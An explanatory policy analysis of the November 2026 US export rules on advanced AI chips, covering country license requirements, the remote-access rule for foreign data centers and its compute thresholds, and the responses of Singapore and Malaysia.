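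- temporary bans on exports to such parties

The last two target particular companies and people, but the others would hurt companies across the country. Import restrictions could reach exporters that have never handled an AI chip. For example, a Thai furniture maker might lose sales if the United States restricted Thai imports because Thai officials ignored a smuggling ring. BIS did not name the law it would use. One possibility is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, under which the Secretary of Commerce has opened investigations into whether imports of semiconductors, timber and other goods threaten national security.

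A downgrade would matter more to Singapore than to Malaysia. Singapore is in A:6, the second tier of partners, so its companies can use some license exceptions that Malaysian companies cannot. It could lose those exceptions for goods unrelated to AI. The threat also applies to any country outside the five that tolerates evasion, which could in principle include Germany.

The word "tolerate" is hard to interpret. A government that knowingly protects a smuggling ring clearly tolerates evasion. It is less clear whether BIS would say the same of a government that has a law but few inspectors, or one that refuses to prosecute because the conduct was legal under its own law. Some uncertainty may suit BIS, since a government that does not know exactly what counts may avoid borderline conduct. But the uncertainty also makes it easier to use the threat in a trade dispute unrelated to chips.

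### Chip designers and the exclusion of Israel

The rule also sorts chip designers by country, which affects chip plants and the companies that package and test chips. Since 2025, these businesses have had to presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in 3A090.a. How they can overcome that presumption depends partly on who designed the chip.

BIS recognizes two categories of trusted designer. An approved designer has applied to BIS and been added to its list, according to an April 2026 BIS notice in the Federal Register. An authorized designer does not need to be on the list but has to meet set criteria. According to Holland & Knight, designers headquartered outside Taiwan and country groups A:1 and A:5 cannot qualify as authorized, and Israel is in neither group.

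Under the November rule, if a chip designer is neither approved nor authorized, the plant or packaging company needs a license to ship certain of the designer's 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world.

Suppose an Israeli start-up designs an AI processor with a TPP of 6,000, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells it to a customer in Germany. Germany is not a destination that requires a license, but TSMC probably needs one to ship the finished chips if BIS has not approved the start-up. If the same start-up were in Munich and met the other criteria, it would be authorized and TSMC could ship the chips without a license. Holland & Knight expects Israeli designers without approved status to face immediate disruption.

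The rule also removes some of the ways a designer can show that a chip falls outside 3A090.a. It is less clear whether this change affects designers in Israel. Legal 500 describes the affected designers as those located, or with an ultimate parent, in D:1, D:4, D:5 or the five added countries, which would include Israel because it is in D:4. But BIS's summary refers to designers in destinations that "face a license requirement" for these chips, and Israel does not face one because it is also in A:6. Designers in Singapore and Malaysia are affected under either description.

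BIS wrote that the change gives the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced chip plants elsewhere. This makes sense if BIS is worried about a Chinese company setting up a design firm in Singapore and ordering chips from Taiwan under that firm's name. It explains the treatment of Israel poorly, and BIS did not mention Israel in its summary. Israel's exclusion looks like a side effect of using existing country groups. A:1 consists mainly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods that Israel has not joined. The UAE has not joined either, but BIS moved it to A:5 in July. Under the rule as Holland & Knight describes it, a designer in Abu Dhabi would pass the location test, while one in Tel Aviv would fail it.

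### Why these five

One argument that the list is too narrow is that trading companies can easily move. A smuggler who has been buying through Kuala Lumpur can register a new company in Manila or Warsaw, where an ordinary buyer still needs no license. BIS used this argument in January 2025, when it justified a worldwide license requirement partly by the risk that Chinese buyers would go through countries without one.

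A reseller with an office and a rented warehouse can move to an unlisted country in weeks, but a data center operator would need land, a power connection and several years of construction to replace the buildings that already exist in Johor. The five-country list therefore hinders diversion through large data centers more than it hinders smuggling through shell companies. BIS can add a country when smugglers move there, though it will usually find out after some of the chips have gone. The license requirement for companies with Chinese parents and the new one for data centers that serve large Chinese customers apply everywhere.

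Limiting the license rule to five countries helps companies everywhere else. The March draft would have required a license for a German company's 60,000 chips in Frankfurt, and BIS would have had to review thousands of sales that posed little risk. Under the November rule, BIS can spend that time on applications from places where it thinks chips are disappearing.

The charge that the list is arbitrary is harder to answer. A&O Shearman reports that BIS applies a presumption of approval to D:1 and D:4 countries and to the UAE. The five added countries do not get that presumption, even though none of them is in the D groups that trigger the older license requirement.

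| Where the chips are going | Ordinary local buyer | Buyer with a US parent |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | No license | No license |
| Qatar | License, presumption of approval | License, presumption of approval |
| UAE | License, presumption of approval; none if BIS has listed the company | The same; BIS has listed eight US companies |
| Malaysia, Singapore and the other three | License, case-by-case review | No license if the supplier reports |
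| China | License, presumption of denial for most chips | License, presumption of denial for most chips |

The Dubai hospital group that wanted 1,000 H100s thus has a better starting point than a hospital in Singapore, even though Dubai is also a major trading hub. So does a Qatari buyer, even though Qatar is in a country group that BIS created for missile technology concerns. The order is reversed for American companies, which need a license in Qatar but not in Malaysia.

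BIS could defend these differences if it had evidence that more chips go missing in Singapore than in Doha or Dubai. It may have such evidence but not have released it, since intelligence on smuggling is usually secret. But it could publish the number of suspicious shipments or failed inspections by country without exposing its sources. Without those figures, the simplest explanation is that the rules come from different years. BIS wrote the presumption of approval for the D groups in 2023, negotiated separately with the UAE, and in 2026 wrote stricter terms for the countries that worried it.

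## The November 2026 rule on data centers' customers worldwide

Since November 19, 2026, the supplier of the German cloud company that wants 60,000 GB300s for Frankfurt may need a license because of the company's customers, though the company's location still doesn't trigger a license requirement. The interim final rule that added license requirements for five countries also created section 744.24 of the EAR, which applies to data centers in every foreign country, including close allies. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s.

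BIS wrote the section because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them. A company in Shenzhen can train a model on rented chips in Frankfurt and get much the same result as if it owned them, although no chip enters China. BIS says it wants to bring remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments.

### When a supplier needs a license

The section covers advanced chips and servers and their software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory, which the EAR list separately as 3A090.c. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can break the rule without being certain who will use the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that no license exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS can also tell an individual company that it needs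 a license for particular goods.

BIS reviews these applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that most direct sales to restricted-country companies face. A Chinese company would therefore probably fail to buy 1,000 H100s for its own building in Frankfurt, but it has some chance of renting them from a German operator. The rule may differ because cutting off a customer is easier than taking chips back from an owner.

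The section does not cover data centers in the United States. As National Law Review explains, it restricts only exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip installed in Texas has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without triggering the requirement, though renting 1,000 in Frankfurt would trigger it.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American companies get no exemption for their data centers abroad, even in the five countries where they can otherwise receive chips without a license.

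### Counting to 12 million

The National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3.89 million | 4 |

The count covers what restricted-country companies can use, not the size of the data center. An operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold. An operator with only 800 would exceed it by renting them all to that company. Once a data center is over the threshold, the license requirement appears to cover every advanced chip going there. If the German company planned to rent 223 of its 60,000 chips, less than 0.4 percent, to a Chinese customer, its supplier would apparently need a license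 for the whole order.

The threshold is low, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import each year without a license. Even at full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount of training above which the Diffusion Rule controlled a model's weights. The section therefore affects many customers who could not train a leading model on the chips they rent. BIS also wants to limit the computing power available for running models, which can take far fewer chips than training them.

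TPP measures speed rather than total use, so a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for one weekend has access to more than 12 million TPP. Katten mentions no minimum rental period.

BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers". These are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough to link them. Suppose the German company rents a Chinese customer 700 H100s in Frankfurt, about 11.1 million TPP, and another 100 in Munich, about 1.6 million. Each site is under the threshold, but if they are linked, their total of 12.7 million is over it.

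Cloud companies often link their sites so they can move work to another when one fills up. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves restricted-country customers from the rest. It also recommends that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the method for adding up sites.

Counting by data center leaves a possible gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,000 chips, with no operator over the threshold. Training one large model across ten unconnected sites would be difficult, but the company could use them to run existing models or many small experiments. If it connected the sites itself, they might count as linked, although the operators might not know about the connection.

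It is also unclear how to count several customers at one site. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests adding their computing power together. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. Two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their chips were counted together, so a cautious operator would count them that way.

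### What passes between operator and supplier

A server maker can't see who rents chips in Frankfurt, so section 744.24 expects it to find out from the operator. The information passes between them as follows:

1. The operator checks whether anyone located or headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers.
2. It gives the supplier enough information about these checks to show that the sale complies.
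3. The supplier keeps records of the information and must be able to provide it to BIS.
4. If the supplier ships without a license, it tells the operator in writing that a later change to a restricted use would require BIS's permission. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the notice must also say that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose has to get the license.

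The ownership check is broader than the test for a restricted-country company, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". For example, the check must reveal a majority owner who lives in Shanghai even if the company is headquartered in Dublin and has no parent.

Lawyers are less sure whether his company then counts toward the 12 million TPP. Holland & Knight think BIS may be treating control, as well as ownership, as a reason to regard someone as an ultimate parent. Jones Day describe the rule as covering entities that individuals in restricted countries own or control, and on that reading the Dublin company counts.

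The rule requires "sufficient information" about the checks, which leaves unclear how much an operator has to disclose. National Law Review interprets this to mean that the supplier collects the operator's customer screening and can give it to BIS. The disclosure could be a list of all customers and their owners, or a description of the screening method and its results. The difference is large for a data center with thousands of small customers. An operator might start by checking customers that rent hundreds of chips, but it would also have to notice if many small accounts belonged to the same group.

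### Why a refusal counts as knowledge

If an operator cannot or will not provide sufficient information, BIS treats this as a red flag. BIS then presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the red flag before it can ship without a license.

Without this presumption, the operator and the supplier could both avoid the rule if the operator refused to answer, because the supplier could then say truthfully that it had no evidence of Chinese customers. Under section 744.24, an operator that does not answer cannot get the chips unless the supplier gets a license or finds the answer some other way. For instance, the supplier might accept a report from an independent auditor who had seen the customer list, though it would have to judge whether this would satisfy BIS.

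The presumption is hard on an operator that has nothing to hide but can't answer questions about its customers. A German company, for example, may have promised its customers confidentiality or may rent chips to a broker that won't name its own clients. Its supplier must still treat it like an operator that is concealing a Chinese customer.

Foreign server makers have the same duties. Holland & Knight reports that these companies cannot rely on the EAR's usual allowance for products with a small share of US parts if they have reason to know, at any point in the chain, that the product will go to a restricted use. A Taiwanese company that puts US chips into its own servers therefore has to ask the Frankfurt operator the same questions an American company would.

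### Customers who train models for someone else

Section 744.24 covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted-country company. In the preamble to the rule, BIS reads "for" broadly to cover data center customers from other countries that train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country, take part in training them, or provide models to such a company.

Suppose a London AI developer with no Chinese owners rents 1,000 H100s in Frankfurt and uses them to train a driving model for a carmaker in Shenzhen. Once the chip supplier knows this, it needs a license to supply more chips. An ownership check would not reveal the problem, because the developer is British, so the data center operator also has to ask what its customers are doing and for whom.

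Training a model on commission is a fairly clear case, but "providing" a model to a Chinese company could mean as little as selling it a subscription. The London developer might sell access to a general-purpose model to 10,000 businesses, one of them Chinese. Read literally, BIS's explanation could cover the developer because of that one subscriber. It is unclear whether all 1,000 chips would count toward the threshold or only the small share that serves the subscriber. Counting all of them would discourage foreign developers from selling to Chinese companies at all, which goes well beyond stopping a company in Shenzhen from renting a cluster.

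Katten recommends that an operator's contracts have customers state what they will use the chips for, prohibit resale to restricted-country companies, and give the operator the right to audit customers and to suspend or end their service. These terms would give the operator something to show its supplier, but only the London developer would still know all its clients.

### When the customers change after delivery

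The duty continues after the supplier has delivered the chips. If a data center later starts providing restricted-country companies with more than 12 million TPP, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The owner, operator or other party making the transfer then needs a license, even if it had no part in the original import.

Suppose the Frankfurt operator receives its chips in 2027, when all its customers are European. A year later, a Chinese game company asks to rent 900 H100s. The chips would stay in the same racks, but the operator would have to apply to BIS before accepting the customer.

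A takeover could cause the same problem without a new customer. If a company in Shanghai bought a German firm that was already renting 900 H100s, the German firm would become a restricted-country company on the day the sale closed. The operator would therefore need to keep checking who owns its customers after they sign up, so that it learned of the sale in time to get a license or reduce the service.

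Katten advises lenders to add export controls to their checks on data center projects and to the loan terms that define a default. A bank that financed the Frankfurt building could lose money if BIS cut off new chips because of a customer the bank had never heard of.

### The 90-day window

Some data centers were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, 2026 (by February 17, 2027) or "face future export restrictions".

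The operator must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. An ordinary application can take 90 days or longer, so an operator that applied on the first day could still miss the deadline. It would then have to stop the service or risk its supply of new chips. The chips it already has would keep working, so the threat matters most to operators that plan to expand.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, less than a month before the window closes. Even if an operator persuades BIS that the threshold is too low, the operator may have to turn customers away before BIS raises it.

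### Recommender systems

The license requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos an app plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

A system qualifies for the exception only if its designers and users intend it exclusively for ranking, filtering or suggesting commercial products, services or content. Anything that generates text, images, video or software does not qualify. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that the exception does not cover systems that incorporate generative models.

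Suppose a Chinese online retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to decide what to show European shoppers. The supplier can ship the chips without a license if it files a report with BIS. According to Katten, the report covers the customer, the aggregate TPP and the supplier's checks. If the retailer also uses the chips to write product descriptions, this license exception no longer applies.

The same hardware can do both jobs, and the operator may not be able to tell which one a customer is running. The exception therefore depends heavily on the retailer's honesty. BIS could compare the reported TPP with what a retailer of that size would plausibly need, which might at least expose a small retailer that claimed to need 10,000 H100s for recommendations.

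It is unclear how the exception applies to services that began before the rule. Katten points out that under one passage of the preamble, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a license. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the 90-day deadline in its overview of the new control and then says the license requirement will not apply to such systems. The overview fits BIS's reasoning better, since an existing recommender is no more dangerous than a new one. Katten recommends that companies confirm the exception is available before relying on it.

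### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing power

BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider did not ship or transmit goods, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale describes this guidance as widely cited and calls the new rule a significant exception to it.

The Remote Access Security Act would have extended export controls to remote access and given BIS clearer authority. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced it in 2025, told Congress that controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the bill passed the House. WilmerHale says BIS had argued for the act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, but the act had not become law by November 18.

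This history supports the argument of BIS's critics, since an agency does not usually ask Congress for a power it already has. But it is not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that was in doubt, and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to what existing law means.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defends the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". Exporters already needed a license to send advanced chips to companies from restricted countries, anywhere in the world, and BIS has long restricted exports based on how the recipient will use them. On this view, BIS is regulating the chip and its use, and the rental is only evidence of that use.

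The argument works well for new shipments. When a supplier sends servers to Frankfurt knowing that a Chinese company will use them, the shipment is an export that BIS can license. This is consistent with BIS's earlier advice that the rental itself is not an export.

A change of use after delivery is a harder case because the chips don't move. BIS can still cite the EAR's definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in an item's end use. Critics could reply that the chips are still used to provide rented computing power and that only the customer has changed.

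BIS has the least legal support for its demand that existing services get a license within 90 days. If a Chinese company was already renting the chips before November 19, there may be no new shipment or change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a license would lift. BIS may not need a prohibition to make operators comply, since it could refuse to license future shipments to any operator that ignored the deadline.

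A court may not resolve this soon. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export decisions from most of the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a company would have limited grounds to sue. Congress could settle the question first by passing the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would also restrict remote access.

According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale thinks this reflects disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. That might also explain why the rule departs so far from BIS's earlier advice.

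### A second test, applied to the past

BIS also reinterpreted an older control. The October 2023 license requirement in section 744.23 covers advanced chips "for an entity" that is a restricted-country company. Many companies took this to mean only chips that such an entity would receive. BIS now says the phrase always covered exports on behalf of such an entity, including when it bought the chips or was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center. "Primary" means more than 50 percent of the total computing power.

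A data center can therefore fail either test without failing the other. The following examples assume one Chinese customer and no linked sites:

| H100s in the data center | H100s rented to the Chinese customer | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 900 | Yes | No |
| 500 | 300 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |

The 500-H100 data center's supplier needs a license under BIS's interpretation, although section 744.24 alone does not seem to require one.

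BIS advises companies to report their own violations of the older requirement. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable", and National Law Review treats the reinterpretation as retroactive. A company that supplied chips in 2024 for a data center with mostly Chinese customers could argue that BIS had given it no warning, citing BIS's advice that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. BIS could answer that the advice was about the rental and not the shipment of the chips, but a supplier in 2024 could hardly have been expected to draw that distinction. The company now has to decide whether to report a shipment that may not have been a violation.

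### Objections to sharing customer data

China objected to the rule at once. According to Global News, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" and said it interfered with China's trade and technological cooperation with other countries.

Close allies have a different concern, because their own companies have to collect the information and pass it on. Germany has signed no agreement with the United States about this, but German operators that want advanced chips still have to tell foreign suppliers about their customers, and the suppliers have to be able to give that information to the US government.

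Foreign privacy and anti-sanctions laws could hinder ownership checks under section 744.24. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) warns that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining ownership data that BIS wants under its Affiliates Rule. That rule would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Parker Poe was not writing about section 744.24, but the ownership checks are similar.

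The GDPR protects people rather than companies, so it probably would not stop the Frankfurt operator from disclosing that a Chinese car company rents 900 H100s. The names and home countries of a customer's individual owners are personal data, and the operator would need a legal basis for sending them to an American supplier. The operator might avoid the problem by reporting only that no restricted-country person owns or controls the customer, if the supplier accepts that.

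Operators also have a commercial reason to keep their customer lists private. A server supplier that learns who rents the most computing power in Frankfurt could offer to sell those customers servers directly. If the supplier also has a stake in a rival cloud company, it could help that company recruit them. An independent auditor could check the customers and give the supplier only the result, but the supplier would have to be confident that BIS would accept this.

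Some operators were already complaining about Nvidia's own limits before the rule came out. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 7 that Nvidia had told cloud customers to get at least 51 percent of their revenue from outside China, and quoted a complaint that this would "definitely hurt business". For a large operator, Nvidia's limit is much looser than section 744.24. The German company could earn 40 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers and still meet Nvidia's limit, but with 60,000 chips it would be far over BIS's threshold.

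## How Singapore, Malaysia and the other listed governments responded

Singapore and Malaysia both want their companies to comply with the November 2026 rule. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it acts against firms that use its territory to evade them. It also offers to help US officials check where chips are. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit for American AI chips that leave the country, and it plans to make data centers disclose the chips they bring in. Ministers in both countries asked Washington for clear rules or continued access to chips, while analysts were more openly critical.

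### What Singapore enforces

Singapore settled its position long before BIS listed the country. The minister Tan See Leng explained that position to parliament on February 18, 2025, in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025). Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act governs the transfer and brokering of sensitive goods and follows the multilateral export control regimes. The US controls on AI chips are unilateral, so Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them. It still expects companies to take them into account where they apply, and its customs service helps foreign investigators as far as Singapore law permits.

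Tan said the government would investigate any company that used "deceptive or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that applied to it. If a Singapore reseller told an American server maker that 1,000 H100s would stay in a local data center, then shipped them to Shanghai without a license, it would break US law. Singapore probably could not prosecute that breach unless its own list of strategic goods covered the chips, but it might be able to prosecute the false statement. Its case would be weaker if the reseller had never said where the chips were going.

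Singapore's customs service and trade ministry warned companies again in a joint advisory on April 4, 2025, according to WorldECR's *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025).

On November 17, 2026, the day after BIS announced the new rule, Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries," according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. But he promised "clear and firm action" against firms that used Singapore to get around such controls, and said the government could help US officials check companies there. It did so in June 2025, when BIS officials inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that both countries have investigated.

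This offer could help Singapore companies get licenses, because BIS considers a government's cooperation when it reviews applications for the five listed countries. US officials would still have to ask permission for each visit.

Wong also said that Singapore tracks the chips in its data centers and knows "exactly how they are deployed", according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. He did not explain how Singapore tracks them. If officials keep a current count for each building, BIS could compare it with suppliers' reports and license files. But Jacob Helberg, the US Undersecretary of State for Economic Affairs, told Asian journalists on December 1 that "knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question", because officials also need to know who can use it remotely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard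 for AI data centres*.

### Why Nvidia bills so much to Singapore

Singapore attracts suspicion partly because of Nvidia's accounts. The Straits Times, citing statistics from 2025, reports that Singapore accounts for 22 percent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but that only 1 percent of the chips are used there.

Much of the gap arises because Nvidia may bill a customer in one country and ship the chips to another. For example, if an American company's Singapore subsidiary orders 10,000 H100s for a data center in Texas, the sale counts toward Singapore's share of revenue, even if the servers travel straight from a factory in Taiwan to Texas. Nvidia gave this explanation to the Singapore government after reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, might have bought restricted chips through intermediaries. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether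 DeepSeek gained access to US exportcontrolled chips* (2025), issued on February 1, many customers use their Singapore entities to buy chips for products bound for the United States and other Western countries.

The 22 percent is a share of revenue and the 1 percent is a share of chips, so they are not exactly comparable. Tan told parliament that, measured by revenue, physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's overall total, and that most of those chips went to large companies and the Singapore government. As the ministry understood it, the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipments into the country.

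Wong described the rest a little differently in November 2026, saying that many of the chips are "transshipped through Singapore, or moved directly to other countries". The route matters for enforcement because Singapore's customs officers can inspect crates at the port but not a server that is invoiced in Singapore and shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. Wong did not say how many chips take each route.

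The 22 percent is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but Nvidia's explanation does not rule it out. A Singapore invoice for servers that go to Texas looks the same in Nvidia's accounts as one for servers that end up in China. To tell them apart, investigators would have to match invoices to deliveries, and most of the deliveries are outside Singapore.

The gap also means the new license requirement should affect fewer of these sales than the 22 percent suggests. The requirement depends on where the chips go, so a delivery to Germany does not need a license just because it is invoiced in Singapore. The requirement mainly affects resellers that bring servers into Singapore before selling them on, and buyers that use the chips there. Wong expected some effect on transshipment and thought Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that local companies and data centers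 use.

### Singapore's talks with BIS

Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, met Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, on November 17. The two governments agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to advanced American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* gives more of the ministry's statement, in which the ministry promised to follow up on "practical arrangements" for "Singapore users". This wording suggests the ministry mainly wanted access for companies that keep their chips in Singapore, and less for traders who re-export them, which would fit what Wong said the same day.

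The statement did not specify the arrangements. They could include a list of approved companies like the UAE's, which would let a Singapore bank or hospital receive chips without a license. BIS could also agree to review applications faster if Singapore first checked the buyer. In February 2025, Tan had said that Singapore would support local companies that wanted to become national validated end users, but that category ended with the Diffusion Rule. Unlike American cloud companies, which already have a route to the chips, Singapore companies now need a new one.

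Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*. Asked about relations with Washington, Teo said it was better to look at the whole relationship than at one part of it. The complaint still matters to the dispute over the list because Singapore can hardly find out what happened to a server outside its territory unless the American supplier or American investigators help.

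### What Malaysia asks of exporters and data centers

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in writing its own rules for American chips. It also signed a trade agreement with the United States that covers export controls.

| Measure | Who has to act | What it asks | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit for AI chips of US origin | Companies that export the chips from Malaysia or ship them through it | Get a permit and notify the authorities 30 days ahead | In force since July 2025 |
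| Data center disclosure | Data center operators | Report electricity use and imports of US-controlled chips | Announced; bill expected in 2027 |
| Article 5.2 of the trade agreement | The Malaysian government | Cooperate on US export controls; how far is disputed | Signed in October 2025, not ratified |

The permit requirement supplements the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, Malaysia's general export control law. The Malaysian telecom company with 1,000 H100s in Johor would need a permit to send them to Thailand, but not to import them or rent them to a Chinese customer.

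On November 12, 2026, a week before the US rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centers would have to disclose more about the operators and large cloud companies behind them, their locations, their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100, they imported. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), 55 of the country's 117 approved data center projects had begun operating.

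Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. He said the Digital Ministry was reviewing whether existing laws could be used against such re-exports. This review is surprising because Malaysia has a permit requirement, unless the chips left before July 2025 or the ministry doubted that the requirement covered them.

He was more cautious on November 18. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had traded or re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and that it would need to know who the tenants were and see their shipping manifests. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. He may have been distinguishing illegal re-exports from re-exports in general, or he may have been unable to prove what he had said a week earlier.

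Authorities can use electricity consumption to check chip numbers, but only roughly. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 10,000 H100s would draw nearly 13 megawatts at full load, excluding cooling. If an operator reports importing that many but uses only 2 megawatts, officials have good reason to visit. The chips might be in China, or they might be idle or still in boxes. A theft of 300 chips would be much harder to detect, because it would lower the maximum load by only about 0.4 megawatts, which a change in the customers' workload could easily hide. Tom's Hardware called it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone, and noted that Johari had not mentioned serial numbers or inspections.

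Johari narrowed the plan after the US rule took effect. In a written reply reported in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), he said operators would have to declare only GPUs under US export controls. He also said the ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China and would collect this information under the new requirements.

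Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, pointed out that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that colocation companies may know little about who uses the computing power. These companies provide the building, power and cooling for their tenants' machines. A colocation company in Johor might know that a Singapore firm rents two halls and uses 10 megawatts, but not that the firm rents most of its chips to a company in Beijing. A law that required only the building's owner to report customers would miss the Beijing company. Tan wanted a secure way to report customers to the authorities without exposing commercial secrets.

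The Malaysian government expects to introduce its data center bill in 2027, if the cabinet approves it, but operators that already serve large Chinese customers need US licenses by February 17. They will probably have to decide what to do about those customers before the law exists. Johari told the operators that the US rule was already in force, although his ministry had not issued an official notice because it was still asking Washington what the rule meant.

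### Export controls in Malaysia's trade agreement

Malaysia and the United States signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on October 26, 2025. Malaysia wanted lower US tariffs, and the United States wanted cooperation on economic security, among other things. Sources describe the export control commitment differently. The US Trade Representative's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions "cooperating on export controls and investment security". Hector (2025), a Malaysian blog critical of the agreement, quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". It adds that Malaysia must help restrict its nationals' dealings with parties on US blacklists, including the Entity List.

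If that quotation is accurate, Malaysia promised much more than Singapore ever has, because it agreed to align its policy with unilateral controls, which Singapore refuses to enforce. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry defended the agreement in published answers. It said that Article 5.1, on economic security, did not bind Malaysia to follow US sanctions, and that Malaysia would act under its own law and in its own interests. It also played down Article 5.2.

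The agreement's status is uncertain. On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was supposed to reduce. Johari declared the agreement "null and void" on March 15, and the government backtracked the next day but confirmed his statement on March 17, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. RANE's *Malaysia, U.S.: Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither government had given written notice of termination. An economist said in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* that the agreement was still unratified in November.

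Both governments still rely on the agreement. On November 25, the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods. According to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'*, the rate could rise to 25 percent if the United States was dissatisfied with the consultations or with Malaysia's commitments under it. Johari answered that Malaysia had been the first to sign and that the United States had promised it a ceiling of 19 percent.

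Malaysia probably has no treaty obligation to copy US chip controls, since it never ratified the agreement. But it will find it hard to claim the agreement's tariff ceiling while rejecting Article 5.2, which covers export controls. If Washington's review of Malaysia's commitments includes that article, exporters of furniture or rubber gloves could face higher tariffs because of how Malaysia polices AI chips. The final tariff rates are due in the first quarter of 2027, around the US deadline for existing data center customers.

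### Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Thailand and Indonesia have less export control law to show BIS. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told CNA that Thailand had not fully implemented its framework. Indonesia has no dedicated law and relies on scattered customs, trade and industry rules. She said that in such a country someone can re-export an imported chip without clear legal consequences.

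These gaps could count against Indonesian and Thai companies when they apply for licenses. Analysts quoted by CNA suggested that Indonesia could pass a dedicated law and Thailand could put its existing one into effect, but both steps would take time.

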